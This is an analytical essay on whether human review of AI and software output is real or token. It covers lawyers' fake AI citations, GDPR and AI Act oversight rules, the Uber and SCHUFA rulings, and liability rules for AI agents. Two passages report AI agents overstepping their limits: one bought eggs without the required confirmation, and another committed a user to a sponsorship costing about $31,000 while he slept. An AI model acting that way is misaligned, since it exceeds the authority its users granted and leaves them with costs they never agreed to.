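Checking every citation in a random sample of filings would show how many fakes get through. This is feasible. After Johnson v. Dunn, the lawyers' firm hired another firm, whose 28 reviewers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fakes. If those filings are typical of the group's work, its rate of invented citations is probably below one in 800. But the lawyers swore that they had not used public chatbots for citations in any other filing, so the audit shows little about how well they check AI output.

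Filed briefs don't show how often lawyers catch fake citations, because the fakes they caught have been removed. Researchers would also need early drafts or the AI tools' logs to see how many invented cases lawyers received and how many they removed. To test whether responsibility caused the checking, they could compare filings before and after a court changed its rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* describes one suitable change, a new court rule under which filers must verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". If fakes fell faster in that court than in similar courts without the rule, that would be fairly good evidence that an explicit duty makes filers check more.

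The cases show that people who are responsible for their citations sometimes still don't check them, even when a check would take a minute. Until someone collects data on how often responsibility does lead to checking, the claim that it doesn't is too strong.

### Is a citation worth checking?

CourtListener, a public database of court decisions, lets anyone check for free whether a case exists. Suppose a brief has ten citations and each takes a lawyer one minute to look up. At $300 an hour, checking them all costs $50. Suppose also that 5% of AI-drafted briefs contain an invented case, that the lookups would catch it, and that courts sanction 20% of the lawyers who file such a brief.

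Vaquill found a median sanction of $3,000 among the entries for American lawyers that give a dollar figure, including awards of the other side's legal fees. With a sanction of that size, the lookups save the lawyer only $30 on average, so a lawyer who cared only about the sanction would skip them. They break even at a sanction of $5,000, which happens to be the penalty in Mata. An order like Manasco's might lose the lawyer a case and a client. If that cost the lawyer $100,000, the lookups would be worth $1,000.

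Raising the chance of being caught would also give lawyers more reason to check their citations. If courts caught every fake, even a $3,000 sanction would make the lookups worth $150. Opponents normally have good reason to look for fakes, and did expose them in both Mata and Johnson v. Dunn. But an equally careless opponent won't catch them. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases* (Amir, 2026) reports that a judge removed lawyers after learning that both sides had used AI to argue.

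Courts often reduce the sanction for lawyers who confess promptly. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. These reductions encourage lawyers to correct their mistakes, but they also slightly lower the expected penalty for not checking citations.

Subtler errors take longer to catch. As Hicks explains, a lookup can't show whether a real case supports the point, so a lawyer has to read it carefully. At 15 minutes per case, reading ten cases would cost $750. These errors are also less likely to be sanctioned, because a merely incorrect statement of law doesn't breach Rule 11. Sanctions therefore give lawyers much more reason to confirm that cases exist than to read them. As AI tools invent fewer cases, more of the remaining errors will be ones that sanctions do little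 to prevent.

Clients can lose more than their lawyers do. On December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court struck two fictitious citations, and the arguments that relied on them, from a brief in a criminal appeal. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the lawyer denied that generative AI had written that section. The court did not decide where the citations had come from, because the duty to verify them applies whatever their source. Mata also lost his lawsuit, as Above the Law reported, though he might have lost even with real citations.

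### A duty to check, even without a loss

A lawyer who files ten citations without checking them has breached Rule 11 even if all ten are correct. In Johnson v. Dunn, Judge Manasco sanctioned the lawyers even though their legal points were sound. By contrast, an office owner bound by an ink order her software agent placed has no legal duty to check it, so if she skips the check and the right cartridge arrives, she has saved a dollar and done nothing wrong.

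Rule 11 requires lawyers to check their citations even if all of them turn out to be real, but judges seldom investigate briefs whose citations are real. A careless lawyer is therefore usually safe until a fake turns up, just as a careless buyer is safe until the software orders the wrong item. The rules differ more for people who do check. A lawyer whose reasonable inquiry misses an error has still satisfied Rule 11, whereas UETA binds a buyer whether or not the buyer was careful.

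The stricter duty makes sense for lawyers because much of the harm from a fake citation falls on the client, the opponent and the court, and the client usually can't tell whether the lawyer checked the citations. The owner bears most of the loss from her own bad order, so she already has an incentive to check when it is worthwhile.

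## European rules that turn on meaningful human involvement

European data protection law, like Rule 11, deals with mistakes that largely harm other people. When a firm relies on software to refuse someone a loan or dismiss a driver, that person bears most of the loss from a mistake, so the firm has little reason of its own to look for one. EU law restricts such decisions if software makes them alone, and relaxes the restriction if a human takes part. A firm can try to meet that condition by having someone review the decisions carefully or by having a clerk approve them without review.

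### Article 22 and the reason to add a clerk

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, a firm may let software decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, legislation authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or the person has consented. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must still let people ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the result.

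Article 22 regulates decisions about people and does not determine who is bound by a contract. It therefore has no bearing on whether the office owner owes the seller for the wrong ink, whether or not she approved the order, though a confirmation step can matter in American contract law. Its exception for contracts concerns only when a firm may leave a decision to software. Article 22 could affect the ink purchase if the seller's software refused the owner credit after analysing her payment history, but the question would then be whether the seller had treated her lawfully.

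The word "solely" gives firms a reason to add a person who merely approves. Suppose a lender decides 10,000 applications a year and pays its staff €30 an hour. A ten-minute review of every application costs €50,000, while a ten-second click costs about €830. If any click counted as human involvement, the lender would save about €49,000 a year by rubber-stamping. If there were a 5% chance of a court or regulator seeing through it, the penalty would have to be nearly €1 million before real review became cheaper. (The lender gains something from real review too, since it doesn't want to turn away good borrowers. But it doesn't lose the flat that the applicant wanted to buy.)

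Openly automating the decision may serve applicants better than this. If the lender can use one of the exceptions and 3% of applicants ask for a human review, 300 careful reviews cost €1,500. Those reviews go to people who think something went wrong and can explain what it was.

### Uber's two reviewers

Under guidelines that European data protection regulators adopted in 2018, a human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and a token gesture isn't enough. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether Uber's reviewers had made more than a token gesture.

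Uber told several drivers that it had closed their accounts for fraud. WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, reports that the drivers lost significant income and had no personal contact with Uber about the decision. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* adds that Uber called the closures final, with no possibility of reactivation.

Uber denied that software had made the decisions. Ropes & Gray's *Uber challenged over alleged use of automated decision making* reported early in the dispute that the company had told the BBC it closed accounts only after a specialist team had reviewed them manually. Uber said in court that software flagged suspicious activity, employees on a risk team investigated under an internal protocol, and two of them had to agree before it closed an account. A lower court accepted this in 2021.

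The Court of Appeal ruled for the drivers on April 4, 2023. Uber had described a procedure but had not shown that its employees' role was much more than symbolic. It had not explained what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before deciding. The court therefore treated the account closures as solely automated, even though Uber said that two people had approved each one.

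The judges were right to want more than a protocol, because the same written procedure can produce very different results depending on how the reviewers carry it out. Suppose the software wrongly flags 100 honest drivers, and a reviewer who investigates clears 70% of them. If both reviewers investigate independently, only the drivers whom both misjudge lose their accounts, which is about nine. If the second reviewer just follows the first, 30 drivers lose their accounts, and if neither investigates, all 100 do.

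Proof of training would have helped Uber, but a well-trained reviewer can still approve a decision without reading the case. A record of what the reviewers examined and how many flagged drivers they had cleared would have been better evidence. A conversation with the driver is also useful, because the driver may know facts missing from the software's data, such as that a faulty phone had reported the wrong location.

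The ruling encourages firms to keep evidence of real review, because a company that claims human involvement has to support the claim. In companion rulings on the same day, some involving the ride-hailing company Ola, the court also found automated decisions in assigning rides, calculating prices and scoring drivers for likely fraud.

The finding also gave drivers a right to an explanation. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), Uber could not cite trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining its decisions. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply with the April decision and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. These penalties were for disobeying the court, not for poor review, so they are limited evidence of what a firm can expect to pay for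 rubber-stamping.

### SCHUFA and the weight of a score

In Uber's case, the software and the reviewers belonged to the same company, but often one firm produces a score and another acts on it. The EU Court of Justice considered that arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, after a German credit agency.

SCHUFA scores how likely people are to repay a debt and sells the scores to lenders. An applicant who was refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

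The court ruled on December 7, 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the most important evidence, that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The court feared a gap in protection. If only the bank were treated as making a decision, the agency would not have to explain an automated decision to the applicant, and the bank couldn't do so because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

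This makes it harder for a bank to escape Article 22 by adding a clerk at the end of the process. If the clerk nearly always follows the score, the agency has already made the decision. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the court interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the affected person does not invoke it.

However, a test based on reliance can be unfair to a careful bank. Suppose a bank refuses 95% of applicants with low scores. Its staff may be copying the score, or they may be studying payslips and debts and finding that the score is usually right, and the refusal rate would be the same either way. A better measure would compare applicants with similar payslips and debts but different scores. If the bank refused 95% of those with low scores and 10% of those with high ones, the score would largely determine its decisions.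 If it refused 60% and 50%, the staff would be relying mainly on other information.

SCHUFA's duties depend on how its customers use its scores. It could ask banks to promise not to rely too heavily on the scores, but it would struggle to find out whether they kept the promise.

Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling broadly. In their view, a decision can count as automated even if the person responsible has real power to depart from the software's output, as long as that output was decisive. On this reading, a firm that wants to show a decision wasn't automated would need evidence that other information can change the outcome, as well as a reviewer with the authority to disagree.

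### Britain's definition of meaningful human involvement

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten Article 22 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The new rules on automated decisions came fully into force on February 5, 2026. Under them, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, "among other things", how far the decision is reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Parliament named no other factor, but ministers can specify by regulation whether particular kinds of involvement are meaningful.

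The Act also narrowed the restriction. Firms may now let software make most of their significant decisions alone if they tell people about them and let people comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The stricter rules mainly protect sensitive data, such as health records. While the Act was still a bill, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected that it would remove the existing right to meaningful human involvement for all other decisions.

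This loosening removes some of the reason for fake review. In the lender's case, approving every application with a click costs €830, while properly reviewing 300 applicants costs €1,500. By pretending that a human decides, a British lender that uses no sensitive data saves at most €670 plus the cost of notices, whereas an EU lender that doesn't qualify for an exception gains permission to use the system at all. But under the British rule, applicants who don't know they can object, or are too discouraged to try, get no human review.

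The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, proposed a fuller test in draft guidance of March 31, 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). ("ADM" is automated decision-making.) A human reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks; and
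- take the relevant data and factors into account.

A firm can use a job description and a certificate to show that a reviewer has influence, authority and training. Assessing the decision and considering the data are the only elements that require the reviewer to work on the case, and they are the hardest to prove. The ICO wants firms to record how the reviewer took part, which would help if the record showed more than the reviewer's name and the time of the review.

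Its example of meaningful involvement is a manager who reviews attendance data before warning an employee whom the clocking-in system has flagged as often late. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count. The human must also act before the firm applies the decision.

The ICO does not accept occasional spot checks, because the decisions that nobody checks remain solely automated. Spot checks can make sense for ink orders because the owner bears the losses from all of them, but a rejected job applicant gains nothing directly when the employer checks somebody else's application. Spot checks may still reveal a fault that affects everyone, so a firm has good reason to do them.

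Some firms apparently fail the test without trying to evade it. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* describes a review in which the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The regulator concluded that many employers that automate recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions without realizing it. The regulator's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites evidence that firms implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

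British intelligence services face a much weaker test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A screen with an "approve" button would probably provide that opportunity, even if nobody read it.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The GDPR regulates decisions that use personal data. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems as products and requires human oversight of those it classifies as high-risk, which include many systems for education, credit scoring and public services. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. An ordinary shopping agent is unlikely to be one of them.

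The Act divides the work between the provider and the "deployer", its term for anyone who uses the system professionally. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must enable overseers to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

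For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition from cameras, the system must also support a check by two people. The deployer may not act on a match until both have verified it separately, with some exceptions for police and border control. Requiring separate checks addresses the weakness in Uber's procedure, where a second reviewer might have followed the first.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers, who must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep any logs they control for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk. A firm that assigned oversight to an untrained temp with no power to stop the system would breach Article 26 even if no decision had gone wrong.

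None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for many systems on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days beforehand, partly because technical standards were late. As of December 2026, the dates are:

| High-risk systems | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as education and credit scoring | December 2, 2027 |
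| Systems that are, or are safety components of, certain regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If a provider lawfully sells one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model afterwards. This gives providers a reason to launch early and then delay major improvements, possibly including ones that would make oversight easier. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

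A firm's compliance with the AI Act will not determine whether its decisions are solely automated under the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a firm could train its overseers and warn them about automation bias, yet still make decisions that depend decisively on the software.

### Does oversight make bad systems acceptable?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, objects to relying on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to perform the oversight the policies require. He argues that the policies therefore legitimize faulty algorithms. An agency can adopt a bad system because a human is supposed to catch its mistakes, and both the agency and the vendor can blame that human when it fails. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes his observation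 that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

Suppose that caseworkers get 5% of benefit decisions wrong and a new system would get 10% wrong. An overseer who catches 35% of the system's errors, about the rate at which the students Skitka tested avoided following wrong instructions, reduces the error rate to 6.5%. To match the caseworkers, she would have to catch half of the errors without overturning any correct decisions. If the law allows the system because she oversees it, her oversight makes the public worse off than it was with the caseworkers, even though she corrects some of the system's errors.

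The result depends on the system's error rate, though. If the system gets only 4% of decisions wrong, the public is better off than before even if the overseer does nothing. Green's argument is therefore most persuasive against rules that give legal weight to human involvement regardless of the software's accuracy. Article 22 is open to this criticism because it sets no maximum error rate for the system.

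The best defence of the AI Act is that it requires human oversight in addition to other safeguards. High-risk systems must meet separate requirements on matters such as accuracy and risk management, and oversight under Article 14 is aimed particularly at the risks that remain. On paper, a provider can't excuse a system with a 10% error rate by pointing to the overseer. The Uber ruling also shows that a court can refuse to count token review as meaningful human involvement. But the drivers had to go to an appeal court to get that ruling, and a benefit claimant may never learn that an algorithm was involved.

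Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works before they adopt it. This addresses the problem more directly than assigning an overseer without such evidence. It would also cost more and take longer, and agencies could come to treat producing the evidence as a formality.

### The duty to be aware of automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt that it addresses that bias properly. The article requires providers to make awareness of the bias possible, but not to reduce it, so a provider might comply by adding a paragraph to the manual. Such a warning may achieve little, since Skitka's students knew that their aid could be wrong and still followed it.

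The duty is also too narrow because it binds only providers. They control the screen and the instructions, but deployers control workload, training and working conditions, which also affect automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read Article 26 as requiring deployers to address the bias too.

Proving a breach would be difficult, partly because many decisions have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider considers it fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the system picks four of ten men and three of ten women for interview, the women's rate is 75% of the men's and fails the test. Picking one more woman would raise it to 100%. An overseer who accepts the original list might be deferring to the machine, or might reasonably think that a difference of one person means little.

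Regulators can address the problem of proof by examining an overseer's working conditions, without having to prove what she was thinking. If a deployer gives one person 400 files in a seven-hour day, she has 63 seconds for each. If a file takes five minutes to read, she can't have read most of them, and the deployer has arguably failed to give her the support that Article 26 requires. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves suggest that experts could look for signs of inattention in the times at which overseers made decisions. This approach works well for impossible workloads but less well for an overseer who has plenty of time and uses it badly. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance testing cannot easily deal with requirements of this kind.

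Providers could also respond by making overseers too suspicious. Constant warnings that the system's output may be wrong would reduce automation bias, but people might then override good recommendations. Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong. If the warnings help the overseer catch 15 more errors but lead her to overturn 30 correct decisions, the number of wrong decisions rises by 15.

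Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, covering excessive distrust as well as excessive trust. They proposed this in 2025, partly because they thought lawmakers were unlikely to amend the Act soon. EU lawmakers did amend it in 2026 but left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged, so the standards remain the easier route. But research on automation bias is still uncertain, and a provider told to follow it might not know what to build. The provider could reasonably prefer a fixed requirement, such as a minimum time per case, even if it were cruder.

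## Rules that could reward real checking

A lawmaker who wants people to check their software agents' work can keep them bound by everything the agents do, or can excuse those who checked. Whether excusing them leads to more checking depends on what they must show to be excused.

### Three rules for the same order

In the ink example, a wrong order wastes $80, and real review costs $1 and catches 70% of wrong orders. Suppose that clicking "approve" costs five cents' worth of the owner's time and catches nothing. Compare a rule that always binds her with one that frees her from the loss if she recorded any approval, and one that frees her only if she proves a real review. Her average cost per order is:

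| Error rate | What the owner does | Always bound | Any recorded approval frees her | Only proven review frees her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | No review | $2.40 | $2.40 | $2.40 |
| 3% | Click | $2.45 | $0.05 | $2.45 |
| 3% | Real review | $1.72 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 1.5% | No review | $1.20 | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| 1.5% | Click | $1.25 | $0.05 | $1.25 |
| 1.5% | Real review | $1.36 | $1.00 | $1.00 |

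At a 3% error rate, an owner who is always bound by her agent's acts will review them, because reviewing costs her $1.72 and every other option costs more. If any recorded approval frees her, she will click to approve without reviewing, since clicking costs five cents and reviewing costs a dollar. If only proven review frees her, she will review.

Freeing the owner moves the loss to somebody else, normally the seller. When she only clicks, the seller loses $2.40 per order on average, and their combined loss is $2.45. When she proves a real review, the seller loses 72 cents from the errors she missed, and their combined loss is $1.72, the same as when she is always bound. A seller that expects these losses will raise its prices or turn agents away. If it can't tell agents from people, customers who do their own shopping will cover part of the losses through higher prices.

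At a 1.5% error rate, a check costs $1.00 and prevents only 84 cents of waste on average, so it isn't worth doing. An owner who is always bound would skip it. The proven-review rule gives her a reason to check anyway, because skipping the check would cost her $1.20 on average. The rule encourages such wasteful checks at any error rate between 1.25% and about 1.8%. Keeping evidence of the review would add to the cost.

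For ordinary purchases, the harsh rule that binds users to their agents' unreviewed acts produces the right amount of checking without anyone having to prove anything. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites a newspaper account of a founder who seems to have responded to losses by checking. His AI tools quoted customers the wrong prices, and he honoured the quotes and kept testing the software to prevent more errors. The case for letting users off is stronger when they can't judge the error rate or can't pay, or when most of the harm falls on other people.

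### Paying only for what a check would have caught

The proven-review rule leads owners to check too much because an owner who skips the check pays for every error, including the 30% that a check would have missed. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, suggests borrowing an idea from medical malpractice law that would remove this distortion. If a doctor fails to treat a patient properly and nobody can tell whether proper treatment would have worked, courts can award the patient's full loss multiplied by the probability that the failure caused it.

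In the ink example, this rule would lead the owner to check exactly when a check is worth its cost. If she skipped the check, she would owe 70% of the $80, or $56. If she proved she had really done it, she would owe nothing. Skipping would cost her $1.68 on average at a 3% error rate, so she would check, but only 84 cents at a 1.5% error rate, so she wouldn't.

A court could apply this rule without knowing the agent's error rate, but it would need to know how often a proper check succeeds. The rule also weakens the owner's reason to choose a better agent. Switching from an agent with a 3% error rate to one with a 1% rate saves her 92 cents per order if she is always bound, but only 44 cents under this rule.

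### A defence of reasonable supervision

A broader defence would excuse any user who supervised the agent as carefully as a reasonable person would. Most recent proposals of this kind concern accidents and other harm to outsiders, not contracts.

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) would generally make developers strictly liable but reduce their liability if the user was careless. He wouldn't make users strictly liable, because they differ too much in how well they can understand the risks. He notes that checking every output by hand could avoid nearly all harm but would remove most of the benefit of having the agent. He would instead expect users to take more care when the developer had told them more about the system's limits.

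A rule that makes informed users bear more of the loss gives developers a reason to disclose error rates. A developer could abuse the rule by putting the error rate on page 90 of a manual and then blaming users for ignoring it. A court would therefore have to ask whether users could use the information, as well as whether the developer had provided it.

The usual legal test of carelessness, named after the American judge Learned Hand, compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it is expected to prevent. An owner who skips a $1 check that would save 84 cents isn't careless. A supervision defence based on this test would avoid the wasteful check at a 1.5% error rate, but would leave the seller with the whole $1.20. The owner would gain nothing by switching to an agent with a 0.5% error rate, even though the switch would save 80 cents per order. Herbosch notes that the victim bears any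 harm that remains once the other side has taken proper care, and that a negligence rule may not discourage people from doing too much of a risky activity.

Kolt suggests a rule that would also cover the choice of agent. It follows the American restatement of agency law, under which a person is liable for negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling the agent". An owner who kept an agent with a bad record could then be negligent even if she read every order. The restatement limits liability to foreseeable harm, and Kolt is unsure whether that limit suits software whose behaviour is hard to predict.

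In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) would consider how much the user controlled. A user who sets a goal and leaves the agent to choose the means resembles a client who hires an independent contractor, and such a client generally isn't liable for the contractor's methods. More of the liability would then fall on the company that gave the agent so much freedom.

A test based on control can reward neglect. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate". An owner who set careful limits might be worse off in court than one who set none. Yao reduces this problem by holding users partly responsible if they knowingly gave an agent blanket authority. But a user who never opened the settings page might say she didn't knowingly grant that authority.

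California's AB 316, as Yao describes it, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim solely by arguing that the system acted autonomously. A user sued there therefore has more need for evidence of what she did to supervise the agent, though the law doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between her and the developer.

The evidence is the weakest part of any such defence. Yao wants tamper-evident records of instructions, approvals and the agent's actions. If records are missing, Yao would let courts draw conclusions against whoever controlled the logging. That would stop a provider from deleting the evidence, but the records would still be better evidence of approval than of attention. If judges treated 40 seconds on the order page as proof of real review, users would leave the page open that long, and they could have a second program open it for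 them.

### What planted errors show at airports

Airports have a better way to check whether screeners are paying attention. Their software adds stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to the X-ray images of passengers' bags. A screener who sees a threat presses a button, learns at once whether the software planted it, and then examines the bag again without the fake image. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that airports do this because real threats are rare. Screeners get more practice and feedback, and the airport gets a record of their performance.

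Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined whether that record measures how well screeners detect threats in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed 1,199,838 planted images that 728 screeners saw over four years at a European airport, where the software planted a threat in 2.9% of bags. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their baggage.

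Screeners who caught more planted images also caught more real items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. This is good evidence that planted errors can distinguish better reviewers from worse ones, but the study had no comparison group working without them, so it doesn't show that planting them made anyone more attentive.

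In covert tests, however, screeners caught 79% of the items, less than their scores on planted images suggested. Buser and colleagues cite earlier research in which screeners considered about a third of the planted images unrealistic. Scores also rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or because they had seen the same fake guns before. As more people scored near the maximum, the test became worse at telling them apart, and the researchers recommend replacing images that are too easy.

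Comparing screeners fairly also took about 100 images each for a first indication, provided the test was still hard enough. Buser and colleagues recommend a higher standard when the result has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining, and meeting that standard took 214 images on average. Ten planted errors may distinguish a careful reviewer from someone who approves nearly everything, but they can't reliably rank two people who are both trying.

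The best evidence that planted targets improve detection comes from laboratory experiments. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among similar shapes. The T appeared in only one display in ten, and people tend to miss things they seldom see. When the researchers added displays that always contained a T, and told students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with hardly any more false alarms.

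But when students in a later experiment looked for both T and O, they improved mainly at finding whichever letter the researchers planted more often. Eye tracking suggested that they looked more at shapes resembling that letter but didn't inspect more of the display. If an employer plants only wrong quantities, its reviewers may get better at spotting those but not at spotting wrong cartridges.

Planting errors in agents' orders would work better for a purchasing department than for a small office. A clerk who reviews 200 orders a day, with planted errors in 2.9% of them, would see 100 planted errors in about 17 working days. At the same error rate, an owner who places one order a week would need about 66 years. If the clerk stopped 70 of the 100, her true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 61% and 79%, which is accurate enough for a court that wanted to charge users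 only for what a check would have caught.

The employer pays for the test, mostly for the clerk's time, and can cheat by planting obvious errors, so an outside tester should choose them. The system also has to withdraw each planted order before it reaches a seller. A test that people know about can also make them complacent in a new way. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see fake threats may assume a bag is safe once the software shows that it planted nothing there.

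### Charging more for late reports

It is much easier to prove when someone reported an error than how carefully she looked for it. Existing payment law relies on this for stolen cards, and a rule for agents' purchases could do the same. The user would still be bound by a purchase, but she could cancel it by paying the costs she had caused by the time she canceled.

Suppose cancelling the ink before it ships wastes $5, and sending it back wastes $80. The owner reads her new orders together every evening, which takes 40 cents' worth of time per order, and catches 70% of the mistakes before they ship. At a 3% error rate, her average cost is $1.23 per order, compared with $1.72 if she reviews each one separately before the agent buys. Her timestamped cancellation is enough evidence, so she doesn't have to prove that she read anything.

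If the user pays the $5 herself, the seller loses nothing and she has no reason to cancel orders lightly. If cancellation is free, the seller pays, and some customers will order first and decide later. Sellers can also cheat, by shipping within seconds so that nobody has time to cancel or by sending a notice that leaves out the cartridge number. The law could start the cancellation period only when the user receives a clear notice, whether or not she opens it.

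Even an ordinary notification can help. Desai and Riedl describe an OpenAI agent that bought a reporter a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery, without asking, although it was supposed to ask before any significant or irreversible action. The reporter's card company notified him of the purchase, so he could have tried to cancel or dispute it.

Late-reporting rules work badly for acts that nobody can undo. If an agent sends money through a system with no reversals or publishes a false accusation, a prompt report may only limit further damage.

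### Requiring review for large or irreversible acts

Yao describes a case that the New York Times reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed Heyneman to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman said he couldn't pay. The organisers threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

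Under a rule that made such a deal binding only after review, Heyneman would have owed nothing for the sponsorship until he had seen and accepted the terms. The organisers would have borne any loss from relying on it before then. That seems sensible, because emailing him to confirm that he wanted the deal would have cost them very little compared with $31,000.

Limiting the rule to large acts keeps most of its benefit. Suppose a firm's agent makes 1,000 purchases with a 1% error rate. Ten of them are large, and an error in one of them wastes $20,000. Reviewing a large purchase costs $30 and catches 70% of errors, so ten reviews cost $300 and prevent $1,400 of expected waste. If the other 990 are like the ink, reviewing them all costs $990 and prevents only about $554 of expected waste.

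Yao would require developers to make their agents describe a planned act and get confirmation if it is irreversible, financially material, legally consequential or likely to affect a third party. Taken literally, this covers almost every purchase, since each one creates a contract with a seller. Desai and Riedl point out that confirming every action may frustrate users, and they want more research on when agents should ask.

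Desai and Riedl also want agents to explain a planned act before it becomes irreversible. In their example, a user tells an agent to get a document to an office by nine the next morning and says it is urgent. The agent pays $150 for a courier. If it had first explained that it was choosing the most expensive service because the user had stressed urgency and set no price limit, the user could have set one. Such explanations would make review easier and more useful, though Desai and Riedl caution that an explanation can sound convincing without matching how the system made its choice.

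Under this rule, a seller could rely on a purchase only by proving that the user had confirmed the actual terms. But that proof wouldn't show whether the user had read the terms or just clicked "approve". Making people wait before the button works might not help either. Becker and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which a forced delay failed to eliminate people's tendency to miss rare targets. Large errors are also rare, so someone who has approved 300 sound contracts may well approve a bad one.

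Users and sellers could also evade the threshold by splitting a $30,000 order into thirty orders of $1,000, so the law would have to add related orders together. A user might delay confirming a deal to see whether prices fall, so the seller should be free to withdraw until the user confirms.

### Automatic limits and Knight Capital

Kolt doubts that people can monitor agents that work at superhuman speed and scale, and adds that some of the agents' work, such as running an online shop, is hard to judge even with plenty of time. Monitoring only identifies problems, so a person or system still has to stop them.

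Stock markets had this difficulty before AI agents arrived. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule for brokers whose systems send orders to exchanges. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires these brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed credit or capital limits the brokers set in advance. The SEC explained when it adopted the rule that the controls must also block orders that appear erroneous.

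Knight Capital, a large trading firm, was the first company the SEC punished under the rule (SEC 2013). In 2005 Knight moved a piece of code in its order-routing software, which broke a function it no longer meant to use but had left in place. In late July 2012 it installed new code incorrectly. When the market opened on August 1, some customers' orders set off the broken function, which couldn't detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders.

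In 45 minutes, Knight's software sent more than 4 million orders, nearly 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight traded more than 397 million shares, and Courthouse News quotes the SEC's finding that the firm ended up owning about $3.5 billion of some stocks and owing about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million, and the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that this nearly bankrupted it.

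Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight Capital sent 97 automated emails that identified an error in the router. According to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, so staff generally didn't review them when they arrived.

A fairly crude control might have been enough. The SEC criticised Knight for not adequately checking the orders leaving the router against those entering it. A router set to stop after sending 100 orders for each customer order could have sent at most 21,200, about half of one percent of the actual number. Knight also hadn't linked the account that received the trades to automatic controls on the firm's total exposure.

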